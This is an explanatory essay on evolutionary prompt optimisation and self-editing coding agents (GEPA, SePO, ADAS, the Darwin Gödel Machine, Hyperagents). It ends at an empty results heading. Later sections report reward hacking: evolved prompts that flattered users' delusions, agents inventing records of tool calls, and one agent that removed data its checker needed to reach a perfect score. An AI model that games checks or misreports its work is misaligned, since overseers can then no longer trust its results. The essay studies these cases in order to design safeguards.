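1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set (three tasks in the experiments) and records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
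3. The evaluator returns a score for each task and, where possible, written feedback, such as a list of the instructions that the answer broke.
4. A language model reads the module's prompt together with these records and writes a new prompt. GEPA asks it to include any specialised facts about the task and any strategy that should generalise.
5. GEPA runs the edited system on the same three tasks and discards it unless the average score has improved.
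6. A child that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

The small batch lets GEPA reject a child after few rollouts. On a benchmark with 300 selection tasks, a rejected child takes 6 rollouts (three for the parent and three for the child), while an accepted one takes 306. The longest search on such a benchmark in the comparison with GRPO used 7,051 rollouts, enough to accept at most 22 children, so GEPA's pool of prompts stays small.

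An optional step called Merge adds a form of sexual reproduction. If two candidates share an ancestor but have improved prompts for different modules, Merge combines those prompts in one child. Merge raised the average score for one of the two models tested and lowered it for the other.

### Choosing parents from the Pareto front

Like AlphaEvolve's grid, GEPA's rule for choosing parents keeps candidates that a plain ranking would discard. GEPA finds the best score on each selection task and keeps as possible parents only the candidates that achieve at least one of these scores. It drops any that another candidate matches or beats everywhere, then picks at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. Here is an invented example:

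| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63 | 2/3 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 1/3 |

Prompt C has by far the worst average, but something in it works on task 3, and a later edit might add what it lacks for the other two tasks.

The same rule excludes B, which doesn't have the top score on any task. B is on the Pareto front by the usual definition, because neither A nor C matches or beats it on all three tasks, so GEPA's rule is stricter than the usual one. If B scored 80 on task 3, it would have the best average but still never become a parent, although GEPA would return it at the end of the run.

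### From one line to a page of advice

HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. In GEPA's version, the system searches with the question itself, summarises the results, and has a module write a query for a second search. That module started with this prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The prompt leaves out that the query is for a second search.

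The evaluator's feedback listed the relevant articles the system had not yet found. After evolution with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the prompt had grown to about a page. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the question's subjects, and that the missing article is often about something broader or related mentioned in the summary. It includes a warning against rephrasing the question and an example in which the summary describes the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

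The model could already write a good search query, and the new prompt stated the query's purpose. The system's score rose from 38% to 69% with evolved prompts in all its modules. The prompt also shows how lessons accumulate as text. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which alternates GEPA with weight training, reports that GEPA almost always adds layers of guidance to the original prompt instead of rewriting it, though the paper's setup allowed only small edits.

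### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA against GRPO on six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching for several articles, IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an untrusted outside model without leaking private information. The other two test mathematics. The table gives test scores in percent and includes MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser.

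| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
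| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 − 7.01 = 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

In the last row, MIPROv2's average is 7.01 points below GEPA's. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA scored 6 percentage points higher than GRPO on average and up to 20 points higher, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt. Over whole searches, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO.

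Most of GEPA's lead comes from the two search benchmarks. On the other four, GEPA averaged only 0.7 points higher than GRPO, and GRPO scored 6 points higher on one of them, the competition mathematics test AIME-2025. That test has 30 questions, each asked five times, so the 6-point difference is nine answers out of 150.

GRPO was a reasonable baseline but not a strong one. It ran for 500 steps of 48 rollouts, or 24,000 in total, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers tried several values of the learning rate and two other settings by hand. They report that studies that train all the weights with GRPO typically use 100,000 to 512,000 rollouts. They ran one check with full training, on a simplified version of HoVer, and found a similar gap. Still, GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, where better prompts gained 20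 points without changing the weights, so the training evidently failed to bring out much of what the model could do.

The starting scores also depend heavily on the setup. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reran GEPA on the same benchmarks and model and again found a large average gain, from 51.08% to 62.46%. But its system scored 47.33% on AIME-2025 before optimization, well above the 38% that GRPO reached after training in the original experiment.

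Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave reinforcement learning a better chance by training until the score stopped rising. They used a larger Qwen model and three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring rules. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA, but in two of the three tasks no evolved prompt fully matched reinforcement learning's score. These results support the claim that GEPA needs fewer model calls much more strongly than the claim that it beats weight training.

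### Why written feedback helps

GRPO received only scores, while GEPA also received written feedback, so the original experiment compared two kinds of information as well as two things to change. The difference in information can be large. If a model passes a test with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit of information, and only 0.47 bits on average when the model passes 10% of the time, because most results are the expected failure. Feedback that names one missing article out of 1,000 equally plausible ones carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. GRPO also learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it can't learn which to favour when every answer fails, whereas GEPA can still use feedback on why they failed.

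The extra information helps only if the model interprets it correctly. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compare the model's diagnosis of a failure to a gradient, because it gives a direction for change, but they note that a diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory. The results also depend on which examples the model is shown. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), showing it only failures raised the score on LiveBench-Math from 34.0% to 67.7% but lowered the score on a set of science questions by 3.1 points.

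### When the gains disappear on new tasks

GEPA can also leave a system worse than it started. Vassilyev and colleagues tried it with two small models on AppWorld, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks with an ordinary and a harder test set. In three of the four combinations of model and test set, the evolved prompt scored 1.7 to 9.1 points below the original. A rival method that edits individual rules in a playbook gained about 5 points in all four. GEPA did improve both models on web research and on ranking answers, and it ran on its smallest preset budget, so the AppWorld results are evidence that it is unreliable, not that it generally fails.

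GEPA keeps the original prompt in its pool, so a worse prompt can win only if it looks better on the selection set. Some of this is luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. If a search compares k candidates on n tasks, and σ is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference from the original prompt, the best candidate will appear to gain about

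(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

even if none is really better. In one of their runs on HotpotQA, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's apparent gain was 1.3 points, and on new questions the prompt did slightly worse than the original. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the formula gave 3.4 points and the apparent gain was 6.0. That gain held up, with accuracy on new problems rising from 85.2 to 90.8%. The formula treats the candidates as independent, which edited copies are not, so it gives only a rough scale.

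Their second model also improved on MATH-500, from 82.8% to 90.4%, and again gained nothing on HotpotQA. This doesn't contradict the original 20-point gain, because here the model received ten paragraphs with each question and didn't have to write search queries, so a one-line prompt was already enough.

Evolved prompts can work well on new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested one on 500 tasks that shared no topics with those used in the search, and the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks used for selection, as expected with so few.

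### Where the advantage should end

Agrawal and colleagues expect weight training to work better than prompt evolution when data are abundant or rollouts are easy to run in large numbers. A prompt can hold only a limited number of lessons, and a model has to be able to put each one into words. Training can combine very small adjustments from hundreds of thousands of examples, including adjustments that nobody could state as a rule.

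A prompt also cannot easily supply a skill that the weights lack. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B at tic-tac-toe. The model won more often but still played well below the level of one of the computer players used for comparison. Its play became repetitive. In 200 games against a simple opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6.

Missing knowledge is less of an obstacle when the evaluator can provide it. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and used compiler errors to retrieve relevant passages from technical manuals as feedback. Without GEPA, the programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. A single evolved prompt raised this to 26.85%, even though the model no longer had access to the manuals. But this works only if the missing knowledge is written down somewhere and fits in a prompt.

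Prompt optimisation may help strong models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no gains from four families of prompt optimiser on strong reasoning models, and recommends a better model or a search tool for tasks limited by the model's knowledge. The gains on MATH-500 show that some reasoning models do benefit, though for one of the two models the evolved prompt mainly helped it give a complete answer in the required format.

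### How much selection adds

Neither GEPA nor MIPROv2 changes the model's weights. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions and worked examples in advance, then uses a statistical model to search for the best combination. With nearly equal budgets, GEPA gained 12.19 points on GPT-4.1 mini and MIPROv2 gained 5.64. This shows that GEPA's procedure as a whole is better, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the larger gain to selection.

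A more direct test changed only the rule for choosing parents. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, always editing the best candidate gained 6.05 points, keeping the top four gained 5.11, and Pareto-based selection gained 12.44. The same model wrote the edits in each case, so the choice of parents evidently matters. But all three versions build on previously selected prompts, so the test doesn't show what a search without inheritance would achieve.

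Chen makes that comparison with a control in which a model sees a few random examples, writes a prompt from scratch, and keeps it only if it beats the best so far. The model never reads its failures or edits an earlier prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, the control matched GEPA's average of about 61% with 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA remained 6 points ahead on HotpotQA, while the control did better on some other tasks. The control did poorly on HoVer with a small budget, so Chen reports a longer run for that task, about as long as GEPA's. The matching average comes from a single run, but it suggests that much of GEPA's average gain doesn't depend on deriving new prompts from earlier ones.

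The quality of the edits can matter as much as the search. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) compared GEPA with prompts that models wrote in one attempt after seeing ten examples of another model's work. On a logic benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's single attempts averaged 59.6%, while GEPA reached 65.5% using the same model to write its edits. On a planning benchmark, the scores were 43.5% and 50.8%. Part of GEPA's advantage comes from picking the best of several prompts. On two other benchmarks, a small model trained to write prompts beat GEPA in a single attempt.

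### Prompts that reveal cheating

An evolved prompt has a clear safety advantage over trained weights because people can read it. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, the evaluator rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The evolved prompts often stated this strategy. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

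Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions to cheat. Cheating fell, and scores on what the tasks were meant to measure rose. Editing weights this way would be much harder. The result is limited because most of the runs explicitly asked for cheating strategies, the cheats were simple, and a few prompts encouraged cheating without describing it.

### SePO: evolving the prompt-writer's instructions

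GEPA improves a system's prompts, but the instructions it gives the model that writes them never change. Promptbreeder evolved such instructions, though it relied on a fixed, handwritten prompt to revise them. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) removes that fixed prompt by having the prompt-writer revise its own instructions.

SePO works in two stages. In the first, the prompt-writer follows its current instructions to write a new version of them. SePO scores the new version by how much the prompts written with it improve performance on a mixture of tasks. In the second stage, the best instructions stay fixed while the prompt-writer evolves a prompt for one task.

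Both stages keep an archive, an approach that SePO takes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The chance of choosing candidate a as a parent is proportional to

exp((sₐ − s_max)/τ) / (1 + cₐ)^0.4

where sₐ is its score, s_max the best score in the archive, cₐ its number of children, and τ a number that sets how strongly the search favours high scores. A candidate with three children is thus about 57% as likely to reproduce as a childless one with the same score, which leaves room for less explored lineages.

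Across five benchmarks, SePO raised average accuracy from 71.89% with a handwritten prompt to 76.38%. When the prompt-writer kept its original instructions, the average was 74.94%, so evolving them added 1.44 points, about a third of the total gain. Half of that came from one benchmark of visual puzzles. Replacing the archive with a search that always edited the latest prompt cut the average to 72.64%. Comparing the archive with a search that always edited the best prompt so far would have been a stronger test.

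The improved instructions also helped with Sudoku, a task the first stage had not included. The first stage cost $37.14 and needs to run only once for many tasks. But it lasted just five generations of two children each, too few to show whether such improvements would keep compounding. Tao and colleagues did not compare SePO with GEPA, so it is unclear whether evolving the prompt-writer works better than giving it better feedback.

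## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) extends the idea behind SePO from prompts to code. It begins with one simple coding agent, has the agent edit its own source code, tests the result, and stores working versions in an archive. Each version of the scaffold both solves programming tasks and helps write the next version. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI published the system in 2025. They built on ADAS, which three of them had developed, and on a much older theoretical design called the Gödel machine.

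### ADAS: one agent designs the others

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed writing agents as code and searching over that code. A language such as Python can express any computable procedure, so the search can in principle reach any combination of prompts, tools and control flow.

In their method, a "meta agent" running on GPT-4 writes all the other agents. The researchers supplied fewer than 100 lines of code for basic jobs such as calling a model, so a new agent is a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. In each round, the meta agent reads the archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea and turns it into code. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is novel, and if the code crashes, it can try to fix it up to five times. The software scores the new agent on a validation set and adds it to the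 archive, whatever its score.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes ADAS and several similar methods as a loop of sampling, evaluating and iterating. ADAS has no rule for picking a parent design or removing low-scoring ones. During the search, the meta agent reads the scores and chooses which earlier designs to build on, so selection is hard to separate from the quality of the meta agent's ideas.

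The resulting agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds, the best agent for reading comprehension scored 79.4 on held-out questions, compared with 65.8 for the best of seven hand-designed agents. In mathematics the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. The gains on science and general knowledge were only 3 to 4 points, about the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of those questions, and rearranging the model's calls could not supply it.

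Keeping low-scoring agents in the archive was useful. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent used an elaborate method for criticising and refining answers. It combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had produced a high score immediately.

The same meta agent wrote each new agent, no matter how good the earlier ones were. Hu and colleagues suggested using the same method to improve the meta agent. The DGM does this by using one program as both the agent being tested and the agent that writes the edits.

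### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had described a machine that could rewrite all of its own code, provided it first proved that the rewrite was worthwhile. One part of the program acts on the world while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of computation, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. A typical measure of utility is the expected total reward from the present time t to the end of the machine's life T:

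u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code)

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching for a better rewrite, so the proof shows that making this change now is better than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber derives his main theorem that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite is globally optimal according to the machine's utility function. The machine therefore never makes a small improvement that would prevent a larger one later. It could even replace its utility function, but only if the new one were provably better according to the old one.

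The proofs are hard to find. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A coding agent faces a worse practical obstacle, because proving that a new editing tool will help would require predicting what a language model will do with it on unseen tasks.

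*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. If an edited agent solves more programming tasks, that is taken as evidence that the edit was good. This makes the idea practical but gives up the guarantee, because a change that helps on the test may do harm elsewhere, and a series of small improvements can lead to a dead end. The archive is meant to help with dead ends by keeping other lineages available.

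### One iteration

The first agent consists of a frozen model and two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or overwrite only whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple to leave clear room for improvement.

An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent has solved a fraction α of its test tasks and has n children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

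w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.047 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent, even though A has the best score, because A has already had several chances to produce a better agent. C could still be chosen, since only an agent with a perfect score is excluded.

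Next, a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code and the record of the failed task, including the attempted solution and the test results. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a bug report or feature request. GEPA makes informed edits of the same kind.

The record given to o1 also includes the benchmark's hidden tests, so an edit could in principle put answers into the agent's code. The instructions forbid improvements that would help with only one software project, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the logs and edits.

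The parent then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the project to change. The design assumes that an agent better at programming will also be better at editing itself.

Testing happens in stages to save money. On the main benchmark, the child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

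Finally, the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. A low score reduces an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent but doesn't eliminate it. In the main run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met the conditions for entry.

### What the agents cannot edit

The agents can change their prompts, tools and workflow, but the rest of the system stays fixed, including the model weights, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing parents, the archive rules and the diagnosis instructions. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository (2025), the program that runs the search is a separate file from the agent and its tools.

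The DGM is therefore less self-referential than a Gödel machine, which could rewrite every part of its software. Zhang and colleagues say that they kept the search procedure fixed because their budget was limited, and that evolving it too could take exponentially more computing power. Later systems make parts of the improvement procedure editable.

### Results on two benchmarks

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes as a human-validated set of real software issues. The agent receives a project's code and a problem description and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The other benchmark, Polyglot, consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the self-edits in both runs and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

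Each run produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench the score rose from 20.0% for the original agent to 50.0% for the best descendant. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

These figures probably overstate how well the agents would do on new tasks, because the same tasks were used to select the best agent and to report its score. Polyglot gives some idea of the size of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues ran the two agents on the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. The full benchmark includes the tasks used in the search, so the gain on unseen tasks alone was probably smaller still.

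The paper reports no such check on the remaining SWE-bench tasks. The 200 tasks it used come from only three Python projects, and 153 of them are from the web framework Django, so an agent that had only become better at working on Django would have done well.

OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. The DGM thus started from a very basic agent and produced one that roughly matched, but did not surpass, an agent built by skilled engineers. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark.

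A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350, far more than the $1 to $10 that Gideoni and colleagues give as typical for evaluating a scaffold. Testing on the same number of Polyglot tasks cost about $5.

A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified was respectable in early 2025, but OpenAI reported that the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark, partly because its tasks or solutions had increasingly appeared in models' training data. The company also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but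 later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

These faults matter less for the DGM than for a comparison of models. The original and evolved agents used the same model and faced the same faulty tests, so the faults don't explain why the evolved agent scored 30 points higher.

### What changed in the winning agent

Zhang and colleagues publish the six edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent:

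- The agent rejects a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again.
- It can view selected lines of a file.
- It can replace one exact passage of text, where before it had to overwrite the whole file.
- When a conversation grows too long for the model, it summarises the older part and continues.
- It produces up to three solutions, runs tests on each, and has a model choose between them.
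- It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results before asking for another, and consults the model about the final choice only when test scores tie.

An experienced programmer could have suggested any of the six. They largely fit the *SIA* paper's observation that automated edits tend to change retries and tool calls more than reasoning about the subject. The original editing tool was a serious handicap because changing one line meant rewriting the entire file. Much of the improvement probably came from letting Claude use an ability it already had.

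Part of the improvement probably also came from spending more on each task, since the agent now makes several attempts and tests them. Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents generally cost more to run than the original, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They don't report what the original agent would score if it made three attempts and chose among them.

The third edit shows why lineages can matter. It came from an agent that later had many successful descendants. Other agents also tried to add finer editing, but their results varied widely with the implementation. The winning lineage includes two agents that scored below their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

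### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, each of which also ran for 80 iterations.

| Version | What changed | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Newest only | always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed editor | the original agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
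| Best only | always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The newest-only version makes informed edits and passes them on, but it ignores scores, so a new agent that can still edit code replaces its parent even if it is worse. In terms of Price's equation, this keeps transmission bias and removes almost all selection. The score barely rose. If Claude's edits had usually been improvements, a long chain of them should have produced a much better agent. Most of the DGM's gain therefore seems to depend on discarding or neglecting bad edits. This is stronger evidence for selection than the GEPA experiments provide. However, the test somewhat exaggerates the importance of selection, because a bad edit also damages the agent that writes the next one.

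The best-only version keeps cumulative selection but doesn't use the rest of the archive. It still achieved about two thirds of the full gain on both benchmarks, and the remaining third came with the freedom to return to weaker agents. Novikov and colleagues did not include this comparison in their AlphaEvolve ablations.

The fixed-editor version had the archive, but its agents did not edit themselves. It gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement did not require self-editing. The share of new agents that could still edit code is direct evidence that self-editing helped with the rest. It was 51.3% in the full system and only 32.5% with the fixed editor. In the full system, unlike in most of the searches described so far, the tools and workflow used for editing also improved.

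It is less certain how reliable these differences are. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gaps of 8 and 10 points on that benchmark are large by comparison, but each reduced version appears to have been run only once, and even the full system has only one reported run on SWE-bench. Test scores are also noisy. The budgets differed too, since the fixed-editor and newest-only versions cost about $10,000 each on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full run.

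The table does not include a version that makes 80 separate edits to the original agent and keeps the best one. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show how much better a long lineage of edits is than a single good edit.

### Whether an evolved scaffold outlasts its model

Developers replace models every few months, so an evolved scaffold is much more useful if it also helps the next model. To test whether the scaffolds transfer, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished agents with a different model or on a different benchmark, without further search.

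| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold evolved on | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

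In the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, which had scored 20.0%. In the evolved scaffold its score rose by 40.5 points, a larger gain than that of the model for which the scaffold had evolved. The original tools evidently limited both models, especially the stronger one, so testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in the original scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

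With o3-mini the same scaffold gained only 10 points. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, adding little more than a point with either Claude model. Gains this small are weak evidence that the improvements work across models, though Zhang and colleagues cite them as further support for that claim. It seems more likely that the search corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

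A better model can raise scores more than a better scaffold. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the evolutionary search achieved with o3-mini. On SWE-bench, evolving the scaffold made more difference than replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How much a better scaffold helps depends on whether the scaffold or the model is limiting performance.

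The tests across benchmarks are the cleanest, because the search never used the new tasks to choose an agent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost matching the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Memorising SWE-bench answers would not have produced this result. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, perhaps because writing single-file solutions gives little practice in changing a large project. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using only Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

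ADAS had already shown that scaffolds can transfer to other models, but that their ranking can change. Hu and colleagues took the three best agents for GPT-3.5 on the ARC puzzles and tried them with other models. With Claude Sonnet, the top-ranked agent rose from 13.7% to 38.7%, slightly below a hand-designed agent at 39.3%, while the third-ranked agent rose from 12.7% to 48.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging its own answers and needed an elaborate feedback system, while stronger models benefited more from a simpler one with more rounds of refinement. Selection with an old model can thus produce several good candidates for a new one, but they need retesting.

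As models improve, some scaffolding becomes unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues accept that recent models can do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, but they expect advanced tools, external memory, parallel attempts and separate checking to remain useful on harder work. Scaffolds still mattered in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits significantly raised the scores of the models it retested. Because all three changed at once, it isn't clear how much the scaffold contributed.

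### A perfect score from defeating the check

Language models sometimes report using tools they never used. Zhang and colleagues found that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a convincing record of a tool call and its result when no tool had run. In one example, the record showed six successful tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these false records become part of the model's input, and the agent later treats them as evidence that its code works.

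The researchers ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether selection could remove this fault. They scored each agent on three programming tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if it made no false reports and a second if it also used tools throughout.

One agent reached an average of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the recording of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting reports of tools that had not run. Another agent scored the full 2.0 after only two edits, but without solving the problem. Contrary to explicit instructions, one of the edits had removed information that the automatic check needed to detect false reports.

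This is a clear case of objective hacking. The agents could not edit the evaluator, but it judged a log that their own code produced, and they could edit that code. Protecting a test from changes is therefore not enough if the system being tested produces the evidence. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see this code, so hiding it reduced the problem but did not prevent it.

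The dishonest solution scored higher, so a system that automatically returned its best agent would have returned that one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model planned to deceive anyone. Selection would have favoured an edit that disabled the check by accident as much as one that did so on purpose, because both would have received the same score.

### Safeguards and selection for safety

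Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can affect. The agents had strict time limits and little network access, and could edit only their own Python code. The researchers monitored the edits and never used the evolved agents in real software projects. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. They nevertheless warn users in the code repository that running the system means executing untrusted code written by a model, which could accidentally cause damage.

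The archive is a safeguard because it records every edit and its ancestry. Sakana AI says this record exposed the disabled check. But a long lineage of complicated changes would be much harder to review than two short edits. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could produce code that people no longer understand, and that a benchmark which leaves out safety could make an agent less safe with each generation.

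They also argue that the same process could make agents safer. If the evaluator measured honesty or transparency as well as programming ability, the search might discover better internal safeguards, just as it discovered better editing tools. They suggest giving agents explicit principles from the start, and possibly adding a component that the agents cannot modify and that could stop the rest of the system. They say the difficulty would be giving the system a reason to keep those principles as it changes.

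The experiment on false reports gives this proposal some support. Once the evaluator measured a specific fault, selection found an agent that did much better on it, though three tasks are too few to show that the improvement was reliable. One agent defeated the check, so a search of this kind would also need other safeguards, including evidence the agents' own code cannot alter and a fresh test of the winner before anyone accepts it.

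## Hyperagents and AIDE²: evolving the procedure that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could get better at editing itself because its test tasks and its self-edits both required programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tasks have no such link. If the task were writing poetry, selection would favour agents that write better poems, but those agents might not get better at editing their own code.

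The DGM also relied on a fixed prompt, handwritten for coding agents, to diagnose failures and propose improvements. A second agent could improve that prompt, but then the second agent would be fixed and would need a third to improve it, and so on. *Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026, avoids this regress by letting the part that makes improvements edit itself.

### One program with two agents

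A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including its own code. Initially, the task agent makes one call to a model and returns the reply. The meta agent starts with the ability to run commands and edit files, and is given the locations of the code and the earlier test results. Its initial prompt is a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

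The search otherwise works much like the DGM's, with the parent's meta agent editing a copy of the whole program, but it chooses parents differently. The DGM's formula compared each agent's score with a constant 0.5, while Hyperagents compares it with the average of the three best scores in the archive, which keeps selection strong as scores rise. For example, if the three best agents average 0.68 and two agents without children score 0.70 and 0.50, the better one is 3.9 times as likely to be chosen as a parent. Under the DGM's rule, it would be only 1.8 times as likely.

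Selection acts on the meta agent only indirectly, because the evaluator tests only the task agent. A child with a better meta agent but an unchanged task agent scores no higher than its parent. The benefit appears a generation later, if the child is selected as a parent and its own children score well.

Several things stay fixed:

- the weights of the underlying models
- the tasks and the evaluator
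- the rule for choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment
- the number of iterations and the time limit for each one

Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed so that agents could not tamper with their own evaluation and runs would be comparable. They used sandboxes, as in the DGM experiments. They also warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them.

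### Results over five runs

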